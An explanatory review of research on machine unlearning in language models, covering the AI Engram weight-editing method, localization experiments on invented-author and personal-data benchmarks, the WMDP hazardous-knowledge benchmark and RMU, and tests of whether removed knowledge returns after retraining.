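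Kwon and colleagues derive the formula by requiring W⁺ to return exactly zero on the reference set. In the second example, only a matrix of zeros could meet that requirement, so the formula gives a compromise between removing the target and protecting the rest, which is why Kwon and colleagues describe the filter as soft. The first example also has a hidden side effect. The edit turns (0,1) into (−1,0), but a developer who had left (0,1) out of the reference set might never test it.

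### Image classes and invented authors

The method worked well on image classifiers. Kwon and colleagues removed one class from a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, then compared its accuracy with that of a network retrained without that class. On a scale where 1 means identical accuracy, their method scored 0.984 and the best rival method scored 0.956. Two retrained networks with different random starting points scored 0.999 against each other.

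In a network with 100 classes, removing one class, such as maple trees, lowered accuracy on others in the same broad category, such as oak trees, by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It hardly affected unrelated classes such as dolphins. Within a category, accuracy fell more for classes whose inputs were more similar to those of the removed class, as expected from the two-number example.

For language models, they used the dataset from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). It contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Since the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors, then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. They can also train a comparison model on only the remaining authors.

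In an example from *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026), a model trained on the full dataset answers that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The comparison model, which never learned about him, guesses a doctor and a military officer. Successful removal should therefore produce a plausible guess or an admission of ignorance.

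Kwon and colleagues removed 20 authors from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters from Meta. They reported several scores:

- **Exact memorization** is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Even a model that never saw the answer can predict words like "was", so they rescaled the score to make the original model 1 and the comparison model 0.
- **Utility** combines accuracy on everything else with the fluency of the model's answers about the removed authors.
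- **Privacy** measures whether an attacker can tell from the model's probabilities that it once trained on the removed text. A score of 1 means the attacker does no better on the edited model than on the comparison model.

| Model | Exact memorization (lower is better) | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Comparison model | 0.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
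| AI Engram, same strength everywhere | 0.007 | 0.880 | 0.483 | 0.698 |
| AI Engram, strength varied by matrix | 0.028 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.818 |
| AltPO, the best iterative method | 0.095 | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

The exact memorization score of 0.028 was better than that of any iterative method, and the edit needed about a thirtieth of their computation. But the utility score understates the damage to other knowledge, because the edited model's perfectly fluent answers about the removed authors raised the average. Its score on other knowledge fell to 0.862 of the original, while AltPO, which trains the model to prefer alternative answers, kept 0.984.

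The weaker privacy score may result from treating the starting weights as zero. The formula pushes each matrix towards no response to the target, but a model never trained on text about the authors would still respond to their names and produce guesses. An attacker can detect an unusually weak response as well as an unusually strong one.

Such rankings also depend on how researchers tune each method. Kwon and colleagues used the testing framework from *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025). When Dorna and colleagues tuned AltPO without using the privacy measure, it scored only 0.06 on privacy and 0.15 overall.

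The biological derivation may contribute less to the result than its name would lead readers to expect. Unified Concept Editing, an existing method for editing image generators, uses almost the same formula, with a small constant added before the inversion. It scored 0.659 overall on the same test, close to the 0.698 that AI Engram scored with uniform strength. Much of AI Engram's advantage therefore probably comes from varying the strength between matrices.

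### Where the formula finds the trace

To choose those strengths, Kwon and colleagues divided the size of W⁺ by the size of W for each matrix. The ratio was highest in the query and key matrices of the attention layers and in the gate matrices of the MLP layers.

These matrices mostly direct information. An attention head compares a query from one position with keys from that position and earlier ones to decide where to copy from, while its value and output matrices determine what it copies. A Llama MLP neuron has an input vector uᵢ, which supplies its signal, and a gate vector gᵢ, which controls how much of the signal passes:

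mᵢ = f(x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ)

A separate output matrix then writes the result to the running representation. Causal tracing pointed to MLP outputs, and ROME rewrites this output matrix, but the matrix was not among those with the highest ratio.

To test the pattern, Kwon and colleagues edited only some kinds of matrix at a time:

| Matrices edited | Exact memorization | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
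|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.028 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.819 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.076 | 0.928 | 0.661 | 0.819 |
| Query and key | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.359 | 0.510 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.505 | 0.968 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

Editing the query, key and gate matrices worked as well overall as editing everything. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the memory is stored in these matrices, because editing all the other matrices failed completely. The result in the last row is less clear-cut, since exact memorization still fell by half and the very low privacy score accounts for most of the poor overall result. The other matrices also received weaker edits if the strength of each edit again followed the size ratio.

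It is hard to tell from the ratio where a fact is stored. Within a layer, the query, key and value matrices all receive the same input, so the formula gives them the same filter. They differ only in how strongly they respond to the directions the filter lets through. The query and key matrices might have responded strongly to these directions before the model learned about any invented author. Computing the same ratios for Llama before that training would show whether the training produced the pattern.

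### Does the edit remove content or access?

The query, key and gate matrices control how information flows through the model, so changing them might block access to facts that the value and output matrices still contain. But a gate can hold part of a fact. If the connection between Basil's name and "florist" is stored in a gate vector, erasing that connection removes the fact, even though the model can still write "florist" in other contexts.

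A relearning test scored on held-out answers could help decide between these possibilities. Kwon and colleagues report no relearning test in the paper or its appendices, although the framework they used includes one.

Other methods have done poorly on this test. Dorna and colleagues applied eight methods other than AI Engram to the same dataset and model. Many of the altered models regained the removed answers faster than the comparison model learned them, as measured by word overlap.

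The result of a retraining test also depends on the data and the training algorithm. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an altered model could seem robust after retraining on only the authors it should keep, yet recover most of the removed content when the retraining data included the removed authors. With one common training algorithm, even the comparison model learned nothing, so that version of the test could not show whether any removed content had survived.

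*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (Schessl, 2026) reports a possible sign that knowledge survives removal, found without retraining. Using Kwon and colleagues' code on three small models, Schessl removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower, then one about the Colosseum and one about insulin. In the smallest model, the average probability of the tokens in the Eiffel Tower answer fell from about 95 percent to 0.01 percent after the first edit, then rose to about 0.8 percent after the other two. The recovery was smaller in a second model, and the third had given the answer a low probability even before the edits.

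The evidence is weak because 0.8 percent is still far too low for the model to answer correctly. The later edits also severely damaged unrelated facts in the smallest model, so the rise might reflect general disruption rather than a surviving trace.

Schessl's other result, about the order of removals, is clearer. Kwon and colleagues propose that a model reaches the same state whatever the order in which it gains or loses memories, and the summary of *AI Engram* for a general audience compares each trace to "an independent building block". The order cannot matter if an editor computes every engram on the original model and then subtracts them all, because a sum is the same in any order. But a developer who receives removal requests over time would recompute the formula after each edit. When Schessl did this, removing the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in opposite orders gave clearly different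 models. In one of the models tested, a fact about the Colosseum, which nobody had tried to remove, survived in one order but not the other.

### Has the formula found an engram?

The formula for W⁺ returns a matrix for almost any choice of inputs, so finding one is not in itself evidence of a memory. It would return one for a random tenth of the questions, for text the model had never seen, or for a network with random weights. Subtracting that matrix would also weaken the network's response to the chosen inputs, whether or not the network had learned anything from them. The mouse experiments controlled for this kind of problem with animals that had explored without shocks. The equivalent control here would be to apply the formula to invented authors the model had never learned about.

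The result also depends on the reference set. In the two-number examples, adding one reference input changed every entry of the filter, even though the target and the weights stayed the same. Repeating inputs also changes the result. If the reference set contained (1,0) and (0,1) nine times each, the formula would capture two elevenths of the target instead of two thirds. W⁺ therefore describes a contrast between two sets of text, and a developer who chose different knowledge to keep would find a different "engram" for the same dangerous fact.

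The most serious difficulty is that the formula treats the starting weights as zero. Llama had already learned English and a great deal about the world before it was trained on the invented authors, so what it learned about them lies in the change from those earlier weights. Jea Kwon takes this view in the 2026 notes *A Structural View of AI Engrams*, writing that a stored memory "has to live inside this delta". But the formula uses the full weights, so W⁺ mixes traces of the invented authors with much older weights that help Llama read any text about a person.

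When Kwon and colleagues tried using the actual change, the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446 and exact memorization rose from 0.028 to 0.617. They explain that restoring a layer's earlier response, instead of silencing it, requires accounting for edits to the other layers, so errors build up when each layer is solved separately. The failure therefore doesn't show that the memory lies outside the change, but it does mean that their successful edits removed something other than the trace left by learning about the authors.

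They acknowledge this when they state the method's limits. They write that it isolates "functionally separable subspaces of the trained manifold", meaning parts of the finished network that can be removed separately, and does not reconstruct what each concept changed during learning. They keep the word "engram" because they think these parts meet all four criteria.

The evidence is weaker for sufficiency than for necessity. Kwon and colleagues strengthened features such as glasses by adding their engrams to networks that reconstruct photographs of faces, but those networks had already learned the features. They did not add an engram to a network that lacked the memory. For the invented authors, that test would mean adding W⁺ to a copy of Llama that had never learned about them, then asking it what Basil's parents did for a living. Because W⁺ consists partly of weights that this copy already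 has, a fair test would need the version of the formula based on ΔW, which has not yet worked.

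## Does knowing the true location help removal?

If a developer edits certain weights and the knowledge survives, either the edit targeted the wrong weights or targeting the right ones does not help. Hase and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct, because nobody knows where GPT-J stores any particular fact. Two later studies avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store some new facts. They then tested whether unlearning works better when it targets those weights, and one found no benefit while the other found a large one.

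### Storing facts in chosen weights

Ordinary training can change every weight in a model. For each weight θᵢ, it calculates a slope gᵢ, which is how quickly the model's prediction error rises as that weight increases, and moves the weight a small step the other way. Masked training adds a switch mᵢ, which is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all others:

new θᵢ = θᵢ − η × mᵢ × gᵢ

Here η is the step size. If experimenters apply the mask whenever the text is about certain invented people, only the chosen weights can change in response to that text, so the experimenters know where the new facts were stored. A mask is stricter than the extra CREB in Josselyn's mice, which only made a cell more likely to join a memory.

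Attribution methods score the parts of a trained model by how much they seem to contribute to an answer, but they cannot establish where a fact is truly stored. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that using one attribution method to check another is circular. The check measures only whether the two methods agree, and they may agree because they make the same mistake.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created an early test in which the true location was known. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 1 percent of the value vectors in a model's MLP layers and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested how well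 five attribution methods could find the neurons these vectors belonged to. When each method selected 1 percent of all neurons in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the best one found 39.9 percent of the correct neurons. The method that Dai and colleagues had used for knowledge neurons found 12.8 percent, and guessing would find 1 percent.

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on passages that the same model had memorized in ordinary training. When they switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons selected by one of the better methods, the model forgot 57.7 percent of a passage's tokens on average, but its recall of other memorized passages also got worse. Attribution can therefore find neurons that matter to a passage but are not specific to it. Chang and colleagues did not test whether knowing the right neurons helps an unlearning method.

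### The right weights did no better than random ones

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran that test on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The forget set was a tenth of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors.

Lee and colleagues first used each of three existing localization methods to choose the 10 percent of value vectors that seemed most relevant to the forget set, then unlearned only there. In both models, choosing a random 10 percent gave better results than any of the three methods. They had adapted two of the methods to score whole value vectors, which might have weakened them. However, one of these, WAGLE, still did worse than a random choice when they ran it in its original form on individual weights.

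These methods might have failed because they picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues fixed the location themselves:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only, using all its weights. This is the model that perfect unlearning should produce.
2. They chose a random 10 percent of the value vectors as the target region and taught the model the forget set by changing only those vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set in two separate copies. In one copy, only the target region could change. In the other, only an equally large random region outside it could change.

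Resetting the target vectors to their values from step 1 would restore the ideal model exactly, so the target region contains a perfect solution.

To compare the copies, Lee and colleagues measured how much of an answer a model must see before it can complete the rest. A model that needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.8. They then blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and plotted what each blend kept against what it forgot. A larger area under this curve means a better trade-off. The table shows averages over five random choices of region.

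| What the unlearning method does | Llama, random region | Llama, true region | OLMo, random region | OLMo, true region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the removed answers less likely (WGA) | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| Does so relative to the original model (NPO) | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Trains the model to prefer "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Scrambles internal representations of the removed text (RMU) | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

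A second score measured forgetting at the point where each model had lost 5 percent of its general usefulness. Across both scores, the true region did better in nine of 16 comparisons and the random region in seven, about what chance would give, and every p-value was above 0.3. With only five random choices of region, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the average gaps in the table are at most 0.007. By comparison, changing the objective (what the unlearning method trains the model to do) moved Llama's score by as much as 0.13.

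One possible explanation is that these objectives are too indirect to benefit from a good location, since most reward only a change in the model's answers. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama to reproduce the outputs of every MLP layer in the ideal model. Changing the random region matched those outputs about as well as changing the true one. A smaller test, using one objective on invented personal records, also found no significant difference between the regions.

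### Cancelling a fact without touching it

In the copy where only the random region changed, the target vectors stayed frozen. They still held everything they had stored about the removed authors during training, yet the model appeared to have forgotten as much as the other copy.

Hase and colleagues had suggested that an edit can override a fact in this way, and the MLP formula shows why the effect may not last. Suppose a neuron in the target region has activation m₁ and adds 3m₁ points to the score for "florist". Unlearning can teach a neuron in the random region, with activation m₂, to subtract 3m₂ points. The net contribution is

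3m₁ − 3m₂

If both activations are 1, the score is zero and the model no longer favours "florist". But if later training lowers m₂ to 0.5, the score rises to 1.5 and the model may favour "florist" again. If unlearning had instead erased the contribution of the neuron in the target region, the score would stay at zero whatever the value of m₂.

Restricting changes to the true region does not guarantee erasure either, because one target neuron can learn to cancel another. Lee and colleagues did not run the relearning test needed to find out whether the two copies differ in this way.

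This result also limits the use of random edits as a control, because edits can succeed equally at every site even when the fact has a particular location, as it did in this experiment.

### Personal data in a scattered mask

Boglioni and colleagues continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. They selected individual weights scattered through the attention and MLP layers rather than whole value vectors. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. When the researchers gave each group only 1 or 2 percent of the weights, the models did not memorize enough.

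The task was to remove one kind of personal detail, such as email addresses, for people in three of the groups, and keep a different kind for people in the other three. Boglioni and colleagues used different kinds because some methods did poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same kind. This makes the test easier than removing dangerous virology while keeping ordinary virology, because those two sets would be much more alike.

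The experiment compared three existing methods with an informed one that could change only the weights assigned to the three groups in the forget set. The informed method used a simple objective called gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

They measured precision as how often a random weight inside the forget set's mask showed more sign of the unlearning edit than a random weight outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several measures of that sign, including whether the edit reversed what training had done, and used each method's best score. The table shows the results for removing email addresses.

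| Method | Precision, 1B model | Email tokens still predicted, 1B model | Email tokens still predicted, 7B model | Change on a broad knowledge test, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 points |
| Informed method | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 points |

The informed method was bound to have high precision because it could not change any weight outside the mask. The best ordinary method scored only 0.515, which is more informative. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suppressed most of the email addresses while changing weights almost without regard to where the addresses were stored.

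The informed method did not always suppress the most. On phone numbers, the smaller model still predicted 1.7 percent of the tokens after SimNPO and the larger one 1.1 percent, compared with 6.3 and 11.0 percent after the informed method. MemFlex matched the informed method on email addresses in the larger model, but it also reduced the probability the model gave to answers it was supposed to keep to almost zero, while the informed method kept that probability at 99.9 percent.

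Boglioni and colleagues then trained each altered model further on personal data about other people. They prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set and counted the people whose details appeared at least once. Because the further training did not include the removed details, a correct answer must come either from information that survived in the weights or from a lucky guess.

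Models altered by AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses. Those altered by SimNPO leaked fewer, and those altered by the informed method leaked the fewest. But SimNPO and the informed method protected phone numbers and driver's license numbers equally well, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers even after MemFlex.

The difference between these fields may partly reflect guessing. Email addresses are easier to guess than license numbers because they often contain the person's name, and 200 attempts allow many guesses. An unlearning method that damaged the model's ability to write plausible addresses would reduce lucky guesses without necessarily erasing more information. Running the same prompts on a model that was never trained on these people's data would show how many correct answers come from guessing alone.

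### The best place to edit may not be where the fact is

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) treated where a fact is stored and which weights a developer should change as separate questions. They taught a Qwen model invented facts either by training its own weights or by using LoRA, which adds pairs of small trainable matrices alongside the original weights. A localization score distinguished the two routes almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the scale Boglioni and colleagues used for precision.

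They then tried to unlearn each of 36 facts through both routes, with the same objective and about the same number of adjustable weights. LoRA worked better for 35 of them. For only 17 facts was the better route the one that had stored the fact.

The 17 matches follow almost automatically from LoRA's 35 wins. If half the facts went in through each route, as the experiment's paired design suggests, a route that always won would match the storage location 18 times out of 36. The experiment shows that LoRA was a better tool for this job wherever the fact was stored, but not that location is irrelevant when a developer chooses among weights of the same kind.

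Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of selecting value vectors, including random selection, scoring each by how much the model forgot minus the damage to everything else. On the larger *LACUNA* model, Projected Causal ranked first with the NPO objective but eighth with SimNPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second. Switching objectives does not change where a fact is stored, so the fact's location alone cannot determine the best place to edit.

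Random choice came third of the ten under both objectives on questions derived from TOFU, close behind the leaders, but on *LACUNA* it came ninth under NPO and last under SimNPO. Yet no selection of whole value vectors could isolate the masked weights in *LACUNA*, because the mask is scattered at random and about 15 percent of the weights in any value vector belong to the forget set's groups. Some vectors may still hold more of the personal data than others, because training may have changed their masked weights more. Some may also be more effective places to intervene.

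Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the update itself. For each group of weights, they estimate what a small unlearning step would do to four kinds of text and calculate

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting. R is the predicted damage to the retain set, and P is the predicted damage to other behaviour the developer wants to protect. N is the effect on neutral text, which lowers the score for groups whose changes would spread widely. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

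This selection method, combined with a rule for revising the selection partway through, did better than the ten alternatives in 19 of 20 comparisons on the TOFU-derived data, though several margins were close to zero. On *LACUNA* with gradient difference, five of eight rival selection methods had higher average scores. Qian and colleagues measured forgetting and damage but not whether the facts returned after further training, so their results provide little evidence about erasure.

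### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lee and Boglioni agree on one point, that a method can suppress facts without changing the particular weights that hold them. They differ in what they compared and what they measured afterwards:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the facts went | 10% of whole value vectors | 5% of individual weights for each group |
| When the model learned them | After all other training | Mixed with billions of tokens of ordinary text |
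| What the informed attempt competed with | An equal random region, using the same objective | Three existing methods that chose weights and objectives in their own ways |
| Test after further training | None | Leaks after training on other people's data |

The studies appear to conflict most over damage to other knowledge. In the larger *LACUNA* model, SimNPO lowered scores on the broad knowledge test by 25 to 31 points, depending on the field, while the informed method never lowered them by more than 1.5. But SimNPO could change any weight, while the informed method could change only about 15 percent of the eligible ones. Restricting an edit to a small share of the weights might protect a model even if they are the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues applied the same restriction to both of their copies, and the difference disappeared.

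Some of the informed method's resistance to leaks may also come from its objective, gradient difference. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally resist relearning better than several other objectives, including RMU and DPO. The objective is less likely to explain the informed method's advantage over SimNPO on email addresses, since SimNPO is also in the more resistant group.

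Knowing the true location probably matters little for suppressing an answer, but it may matter more for erasing the stored fact. Lee's random-region result shows that suppression can leave the stored facts untouched, and the email result suggests that such facts are easier to bring back. The equal results on phone and license numbers remain unexplained. If precise edits erase facts while imprecise ones only suppress answers, the model edited with SimNPO should have leaked more of those numbers too, unless the training on other people's data was too weak to bring them back.

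An experiment that combines the two designs could settle much of this. A researcher would unlearn the same facts with the same objective in the true region and in several random regions of equal size, then compare the models at equal levels of forgetting and general ability. The researcher would then retrain each model on some of the removed facts and test it on the rest. The baseline would be the model from step 1 of Lee's procedure, which never learned the forget set. If location matters for erasure, the facts left out of retraining should return quickly in the models edited in random regions, while the model edited in the true region should do no better on them than the baseline. If the facts return equally fast in both cases, the objectives suppress facts even when they act on the right weights. Resetting the target weights to their earlier values would show what complete erasure looks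 like.

### A random mask is not a natural memory

Both studies confined facts to randomly chosen weights. They can show what happens when a fact's location is known, but not where facts are stored when training can change every weight. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to ordinary training. They chose a 10 percent region partly because it learned the forget set about as well as the whole model did, which they hoped would make the result more general.

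A scattered mask may also be unusually hard for existing methods to find. AlphaEdit and MemFlex look for layers or modules where knowledge is concentrated, and a random mask doesn't concentrate it anywhere. So although their precision was no better than chance, they might still find a fact that ordinary training had stored in a few neighboring layers.

Invented phone numbers may be easier to separate from a model's other knowledge than most real subjects are. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on simple stories without any mask, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times so that the models memorized them. In a comparison set, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two attribution methods to find the neurons responsible and switched those neurons off. Removing the random strings did relatively little harm to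 the models' general ability. Removing ordinary stories did more harm, and one of the methods also removed less of them. Training seems to store natural text partly in the components that the model uses for language in general. An explanation of how a virus enters cells resembles the stories more than it resembles a random string such as a license number.

Even using a mask to control which neurons a text can change does not guarantee that the rest of the model will work without them. In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues let the repeated stories change only some MLP neurons and all other text change only the rest. As training went on, switching off the neurons assigned to the stories worsened the model's predictions on new text more and more, because the other neurons had come to depend on them as they developed together. The same kind of dependence could arise in *LACUNA*, since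 ordinary text keeps changing every weight while the model learns the personal data. The experimenters know which weights the personal data changed, but the model also uses those weights for other text.

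## Removing hazardous knowledge from a finished model

Most of the experiments so far used facts that nobody needs to remove, such as the city where a landmark stands. A developer worried about misuse would want to remove much more, namely everything in a model that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Filtering such text out of the training data is a separate approach that can't be applied to a finished model.

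### A benchmark of stand-in questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test that most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent.

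The questions are proxies because a public list of dangerous ones would help an attacker. Each covers something that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. To check that the proxies work, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. The language model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

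A low score suggests that an unaltered model lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a high score does not prove that the model could help, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

### How RMU works

The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), one of the methods that Lee and colleagues later tested in chosen and random regions. Write h(t) for the running representation at token t after a chosen layer ℓ, and h₀(t) for its value in the original model. RMU picks a random vector u of length one, keeps it fixed, and stretches it by a factor c. It then trains the model to lower a loss with two parts:

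forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − cu‖² over hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The first part of the loss pushes the representation of every token in hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector. The second part keeps the representations of ordinary text as they were, and α sets the balance between the two.

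Training changes only the MLP weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. Li and colleagues tried values of ℓ from the third layer to the last and chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 for Yi-34B. Their hazardous text came from biology papers used to write the benchmark questions and from GitHub passages about hacking, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

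Nothing in the loss refers to where the model stores the knowledge. An earlier version of the method pushed representations in a chosen direction, but Li and colleagues found that it worked because it made the representations longer, which leaves later layers unable to process them. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad knowledge test that includes some introductory questions on neighboring subjects.

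| Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

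WMDP scores fell close to the level of guessing while the average MMLU score hardly moved, but the models did much worse on subjects related to the hazardous material. Two of the three models did no better than guessing on introductory virology, and all three lost about 20 points or more on computer security.

### Where removal stands in 2026

These 2024 results come from models that are now old, but researchers still use both the method and the test. In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues described RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods and proposed a gentler alternative, PINT. It removes the statistical link between a representation and the next token instead of collapsing all hazardous text to one point.

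Newer methods lower scores on hazardous-knowledge questions further. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports scores near guessing in biology and cybersecurity, the subjects it targeted, with little loss elsewhere. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two small models, one of which is still Zephyr-7B, from 2023.

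A better score does not show that the knowledge is gone. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge remains. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by their intended goal and places RMU among those meant to suppress knowledge. It also reviews evidence that many methods designed to remove knowledge only suppress it in practice.

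### Do the answers come back?

Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU did more than hide the answers. Probes trained on the altered models' activations found the right answer only slightly more often than chance. An automated attack that quickly got the original Yi-34B to answer failed on the altered version. The probe result is weak evidence, however, because RMU scrambles the activations that a probe reads and may leave the weights of later layers intact.

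In another test, however, they trained an altered model further on the cybersecurity text, and its score recovered. They concluded that RMU does not protect a model whose weights are public. But that text contained the removed material, so the model might simply have learned it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by scoring only removed facts that they had left out of the retraining and that nobody could work out from the rest. One of their datasets was a version of WMDP without the questions that overlapped or tested a skill. They mainly used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and measured

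recovery rate = accuracy of the altered model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods tested: RMU, gradient difference, and training on false answers. This counts only edits that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 percent.

The 88 percent recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived unlearning, because it includes correct guesses. An altered model with no knowledge left would still score 25 percent by guessing. If the original model scored 60 percent, that would count as a recovery rate of 42 percent, and a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 53 percent. That is roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge had survived.

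Stronger edits did not prevent recovery. On a set of historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, and retraining still brought back most of the answers. In the 2026 TRIAGE tests, two altered Llama models also recovered performance on hazardous questions.

Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays, then tried to remove them. With gradient difference and with training on false answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent, so the models answered fewer than 35 percent of the held-out questions correctly. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2 percent after the same retraining. RMU's recovery rate was high even here. Success in removing recently added facts, such as those about TOFU's invented authors, may therefore be weak evidence that a method can remove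 virology that a model learned in its original training.

Deeb and Roger also built a case where they knew the knowledge was still present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent. This shows that the test can detect hidden knowledge. It could still miss facts hidden by separate edits in different parts of the model, because undoing one edit would not undo the others.

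### Following the weights that encode a concept

Retraining detects surviving knowledge only indirectly. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked directly at the weights, examining the value vectors of MLP neurons. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix shows which words it promotes. Some vectors promote words that clearly belong together, and Hong and colleagues call these concept vectors. The words promoted by one concept vector included "Herm", "wand" and "magic", which identify it with Harry Potter.

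They searched the chat version of Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B, which have 352,256 value vectors each. GPT-4 rated how clearly each candidate's top 200 words expressed one concept, and they picked the best by hand. They then added noise to each chosen vector and kept it only if this changed answers about its concept much more than answers about five other concepts. This left 285 concept vectors, 105 in Llama and 180 in OLMo, mostly in the middle and upper layers.

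Next they unlearned each concept with standard methods. The table gives results for Llama. The first column of numbers compares a vector's top words before and after unlearning, and the other two measure how closely the altered model's answers match its original ones. In all three columns, 1 means no change.

| Method | Overlap of top words | Match on the removed concept | Match on other concepts |
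|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU, strengthened | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT, trained towards maximum uncertainty | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise added directly to the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The fine-tuning methods changed the model's answers drastically but barely changed the concept vectors. RMU's design partly explains its small effect on the vectors. Its published setting for Zephyr-7B changes only layers 5 to 7, whereas Llama's concept vectors lie in layers 12 to 27.

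Damaging the vector directly had the opposite effect. It erased the list of words and left other concepts almost intact, but the model's answers about the target still had a match score above 0.5 with its original answers. In OLMo, the score fell further, to 0.331, compared with 0.786 for other concepts. Hong and colleagues write that this removes the associated knowledge. That is true of what the vector encoded but only partly true of the model, because, as they acknowledge, other weights probably hold information about the concept too.

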